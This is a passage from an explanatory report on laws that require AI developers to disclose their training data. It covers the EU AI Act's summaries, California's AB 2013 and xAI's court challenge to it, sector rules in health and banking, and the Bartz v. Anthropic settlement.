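| Synthetic data | Which models on the market generated the data | The prompts |
| Processing | How it respects opt-outs and removes illegal content | Filter thresholds and rejected documents |

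Some of these fields are very coarse. The middle size band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so it covers both Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens and a training set nearly 6,000 times smaller. A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type. Small companies can list the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. According to the Act's preamble, the summary should be broad rather than technically detailed, so that copyright holders can use it without developers having to expose trade secrets.

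Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, order its provider to comply, and impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No fine for a missing or vague summary is publicly known so far.

### What European officials can see

Providers of general-purpose models must also keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises them. The documentation must describe where the training data came from, how the provider obtained, selected and filtered them, and how it looked for unsuitable sources and biases. Officials can therefore ask about decisions that the public summary leaves out. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from this requirement unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk.

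The rules are stricter for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but legislators postponed them. The duties will now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as sensitive, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need a safety assessment, such as lifts.

From then on, a provider must have procedures for choosing its data, recording their origin, and labelling and cleaning them. For personal data, it must also know why they were first collected. It must write down its assumptions about what the data measure, check for biases and identify gaps. The provider must describe the datasets' provenance and selection in a technical file and keep that file for ten years after the system goes on the market. National inspectors can read the file and, if necessary, examine the training data.

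If Northmoor, the invented hospital, sold its note-summarising model as a high-risk system, an inspector could ask why the hospital had left notes of fewer than 20 words out of the training data. The rules don't require the file to name the engineer who proposed leaving them out or the manager who approved it. The Act also requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, but these cover what a system does in use, so they aren't an audit trail of its training.

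### California's twelve topics

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*, a developer must post documentation on its website before making a generative AI system, free or paid, available to Californians. The duty covers systems released since 1 January 2022 and applies again after each substantial modification, including retraining or fine-tuning that materially changes what the system can do.

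*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics the law covers. A developer must give the sources or owners of its datasets, explain how the data serve the system's purpose, describe the types of data points, and state their number, exactly or as a range. It must also say whether any data have copyright or similar protection, whether it bought or licensed them, and whether they include personal information or aggregate consumer information. The remaining topics are data cleaning, dates and synthetic data. The law exempts systems built solely for security, aircraft operation or federal defence, but not small companies or open models.

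The developer must disclose the period in which it collected the data and the dates on which it first used them, but readers learn little from these about when the text was written. The rule on synthetic data is weaker than Europe's. According to the text on FindLaw, the developer must disclose whether it used synthetic data but can choose whether to explain why. It doesn't have to name the model that generated the synthetic data, even though hidden traits pass most readily between models with the same base.

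AB 2013 has no penalties of its own. Perkins Coie's *AB 2013 New California AI Law Mandates Disclosure GenAI Training Data* cites a legislative analysis predicting that the state would enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The law firm also warns that developers may have to reconstruct records for older models. A company that kept no log in 2022 might be able to recover a list of datasets from old invoices and code, but probably not the date it first used each one.

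### xAI's challenge

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, three days before the law took effect. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that the company applied on 16 January for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped enforcement during the case.

In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI argued that developers spend heavily on finding sources their rivals don't use, so forcing it to reveal its sources would take its property without compensation. It also argued that the state was compelling it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment, and that the law was unconstitutionally vague because a developer can't tell how much detail is enough and may disclose too much to be safe. In xAI's view, only its competitors would benefit from the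 summaries, because consumers care how well a model performs.

The property argument has some legal precedent. In 1984, the US Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets can be property, in a case about pesticide data that Monsanto had given to the government. But it found no taking where Monsanto had submitted data knowing that officials might disclose them. xAI also cites a 2002 appeals court decision that blocked a Massachusetts law under which the state could have published tobacco companies' ingredient lists.

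Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request for an injunction in early March. xAI had not yet shown that it was likely to win, according to CGTN's *xAI loses bid to halt California AI data disclosure law* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. A company can't publicly reveal the secret it wants to protect, but courts can accept evidence of it under seal.

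The speech argument depends on how strictly judges examine the law. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which would require California to show a compelling reason for the law and a close fit between the law and that reason. Bernal used intermediate scrutiny, under which the state needs a substantial interest and can't demand much more than that interest requires. A third standard, from a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertising, is easier for the state to meet. It lets a government require purely factual, uncontroversial statements about a product if the requirement is reasonable and not unduly burdensome. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that a broad ruling for xAI could also threaten California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and transparency laws in New York and Illinois.

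xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In his July brief, Bonta called the summaries "classic commercial speech" that would help people choose between models, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The state also said that xAI hadn't identified a single trade secret that it would have to publish. In a supporting brief, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) compared the summary to an ingredient label and pointed out that developers don't have to hand over datasets, algorithms or source code. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes its own brief in favour of the more relaxed standard. xAI replied in September that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what to collect.

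The ingredient comparison is fair for a summary that says "licensed news articles", because many developers have those. It fits less well if the summary names an obscure archive that no rival has found. In its complaint in *xAI v. Bonta*, quoted in Simpson, xAI claims that such datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". How convincing that is depends on how much detail California requires, which the law doesn't settle.

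Three judges heard the appeal on 18 November. They appeared sceptical of xAI's case and mentioned earlier rulings on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. Popular AI reports that one of them, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

The climate ruling, from nine days earlier, partly supports each side. Mayer Brown's *U.S. Court Of Appeals For The Ninth Circuit Issues Ruling* (2026) explains that the court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. But the court found that requiring companies to report their suppliers' and customers' emissions, or their financial risks from climate change, probably violated the First Amendment. A training summary is like the permitted reports because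 it states facts about the company's own product, though xAI could argue that a vendor's methods are more like a supplier's emissions.

The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and AB 2013 remains in force. If xAI loses this appeal, it can still pursue its constitutional claims in the lower court, where Bernal has paused the case.

### What have developers published?

Small developers have shown that a good European training-data summary is feasible. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes a Mozilla-supported study of five published summaries. Four met the standard and one, for Microsoft's Phi, did not. The four included the summaries for Hugging Face's SmolLM and for Apertus, a Swiss model whose summary received top marks throughout.

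The researchers found no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI. Some companies had published a paragraph or two about training data in other documents, but these fell well short of the template. Blankvoort and colleagues suspect that large developers were taking advantage of the year in which the duty applied but the Commission couldn't yet enforce it. Their article appeared in March 2026, so it doesn't cover how companies responded when that year ended in August. The five summaries also came mostly from open-source developers, who have less to hide and often publish their data anyway.

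Large companies responded more quickly to California's law. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had already published summaries when xAI's lawsuit was new. OpenAI's summary covers its systems together, lists broad groups of sources, and gives around 2018 as the start of collection. Readers can't tell which groups were used for which model, or when a particular source was added. xAI has also published a disclosure that lists broad groups, even though it is challenging the law. If California accepts such general statements, complying probably reveals few trade secrets but does little to help consumers compare models.

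In October, Orr described early compliance as vague at best. He also cited Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index of December 2025, which found that training data was still among the subjects developers disclosed least about. The 13 companies averaged about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The fall in the average is hard to interpret because the index's questions and the companies it covers changed, but IBM's score suggests that a large company can disclose much more than most do.

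### Health and banking

Medical regulators are more interested in which patients are in the data than in which websites it came from. A diagnostic program trained on X-rays from one hospital's machine may fail elsewhere. In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended that makers of AI medical devices describe where and how they collected their training and test data, who the patients were and how experts labelled the images. Makers submit much of this in a confidential application, although the FDA also encouraged them to give users a short public description.

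Some clinical decision support software isn't legally a medical device, because it supports a doctor's judgement and lets her check the basis for each recommendation. In its guidance on this exception, revised in January 2026, the FDA recommends that developers describe the data behind the software clearly enough for a doctor to judge whether the data suit her patient.

Separate US rules cover decision support in certified electronic health records. From January 2025, developers had to give hospitals information about the predictive tools they supplied, including which patients they had included in the training data and which they had excluded. Most disclosure laws don't mention excluded data. The US health department proposed dropping these requirements in December 2025 as part of a plan to reduce regulation. In Europe, the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats many AI medical devices as high-risk,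 so its duties for them begin in August 2028.

In 2011 American regulators told banks to check that a statistical model's data were suitable and to document the model well enough for an outsider to understand its workings and limits. Under EU rules, a bank that uses its own model to decide how much capital it needs must show that the data are accurate, complete and representative of its borrowers. The AI Act's duties for software that assesses individuals' creditworthiness will apply from 2 December 2027, and banks can keep the new documentation in the files they already maintain for financial supervisors.

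American lenders generally have to keep consumer credit applications, including rejected ones, for 25 months. An auditor can therefore compare the people who applied with those whose repayments are in the training data. This works for models that a bank builds from its own records. If the bank buys a general language model and fine-tunes it, the bank's records begin with the purchase, so it has to rely on the seller for information about anything earlier.

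### When origin decides who is liable

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic, the maker of Claude, for using their books. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on the books was fair use, an American exception to copyright. He also allowed Anthropic to buy printed books, scan them and keep the scans. But he did not accept the company's reasons for building a permanent library that included more than 7 million pirated copies.

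A scan of a purchased novel and a pirated copy can contain identical text, and a model could learn the same things from either. A court could not use text search or membership inference to determine which copy was lawful. Anthropic's liability depended on how it had obtained each file, so invoices and download records were better evidence than anything in the model.

The parties agreed on a $1.5 billion settlement in September 2025. Alsup wouldn't give it preliminary approval until the lawyers had supplied a list of the works it covered. The list had about 482,000 entries, so the settlement came to roughly $3,100 per entry before legal fees. To qualify, a book needed a standard identifier, such as an ISBN, and a timely copyright registration. The list was much shorter than the 7 million downloads because of these requirements and because the downloads included duplicates.

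The lawyers could compile it because the pirate libraries LibGen and PiLiMi kept catalogues. When Alsup defined the group of authors who could sue together, he left out Books3, a third pirated collection, partly because its files lacked the information needed to identify the books reliably. Poor metadata made it harder for authors to get compensation, even if a company had copied their books in the same way.

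The district court's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the case settled before an appeals court could review it. The case could either encourage or discourage record-keeping. A developer that buys books has a good reason to keep the receipts, but one that uses doubtful sources has a reason to keep its public summary vague, because naming a source could lead to a lawsuit. Orr similarly says that copyright litigation in general has encouraged developers to be secretive.

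### Reasons, secrets and security

Orr objects to disclosure laws mainly because a list of contents shows what is in a dataset but not why it is there. Even a much more detailed list wouldn't fix this. If a developer states that 2% of its text comes from health websites, a reader can't tell whether the developer wanted only 2%, whether most health pages failed an obscenity filter, or whether nobody thought about it. Each explanation calls for a different correction. Orr adds that people can't contest a decision if the published account doesn't show that anyone made one.

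Orr's criticism applies most strongly to public summaries. Foley & Lardner's *I Build Generative AI Technology* (2024) reproduces a part of AB 2013 that does require developers to give one kind of reason, the intended purpose of any cleaning or processing. But a developer can satisfy it with a phrase such as "to improve quality", which would describe almost any filter. European officials can ask for the selection methods and, for high-risk systems, the assumptions behind them.

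Developers can reply that their reasons for selecting data are even more sensitive than the data's contents. A rival that learns a company's sources still has to work out the filters and proportions, while an explanation of why the company doubled the share of mathematics could save the rival months of experiments. American laboratories reportedly pay a premium for exclusive data, which supports the claim that secrecy has commercial value.

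Security is also a reason to withhold some details. Attackers can search a public list of web addresses for expired domains to buy. If a developer published its filter's exact rules, propagandists could test their articles before putting them online. But attackers already know that most developers use Common Crawl, so withholding its name protects very little.

Neither argument justifies withholding everything. A developer could publish its broad reasons for including or excluding a type of source, and show officials the thresholds, proportions and contracts. It could also delay publishing a list of domains until it had saved the pages and recorded their hashes, although an attacker might still use the list to plan for the next model.

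### Could an outsider trace one page?

None of the rules for developers gives people a general right to be told whether a company trained its chatbot on something they wrote.

| Route | What she could learn | Why it may not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | Whether the club's domain is among those that supplied most text | The list covers domains from the provider's own crawlers, not pages |
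| EU technical documentation | Nothing directly | Only officials can demand it |
| AB 2013 summary | Broad sources and a collection period | Developers don't have to list individual works |
| Health and banking rules | How a developer chose patients or borrowers | They don't cover her article |
| European data protection law | Which personal data about her the company holds, and any available information about their source | It covers data about her, not her writing as such |
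| Copyright lawsuit | Possibly whether the article is in the files | Cost, and a court has to allow the search |

If the company got the article from Common Crawl, the European summary would name Common Crawl as a public dataset but wouldn't have to list the domains it contains. Under data protection law, the beekeeper could ask about her name or email address, but the company might answer that it can't reliably identify her in billions of documents.

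California legislators have considered a more direct right, which would let copyright owners ask a developer whether their work was in its training data without searching the data themselves. The bill, listed in AGORA as *California AB 412 (Use of copyrighted material in Generative AI)*, defines an "approximate content fingerprint", a compact representation of a work that could still match after small changes to the text. It was still a proposal in April 2026.

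Lawsuits have allowed more thorough searches, though few people could afford one. In a copyright case that authors brought against OpenAI, the parties agreed in 2024 that the authors' lawyers could inspect training data in a secure room, on a computer without an internet connection. The lawyers could look for particular books while OpenAI's secrets stayed protected.

An official with access to a high-risk system's training data could run the same kind of search if the developer still had the data. The AI Act's ten-year rule covers the technical file but not the datasets it describes. If the developer deleted the pages after training and kept no hashes, the official could not check whether the data had included the beekeeper's article, even if the file correctly listed "hobby websites".
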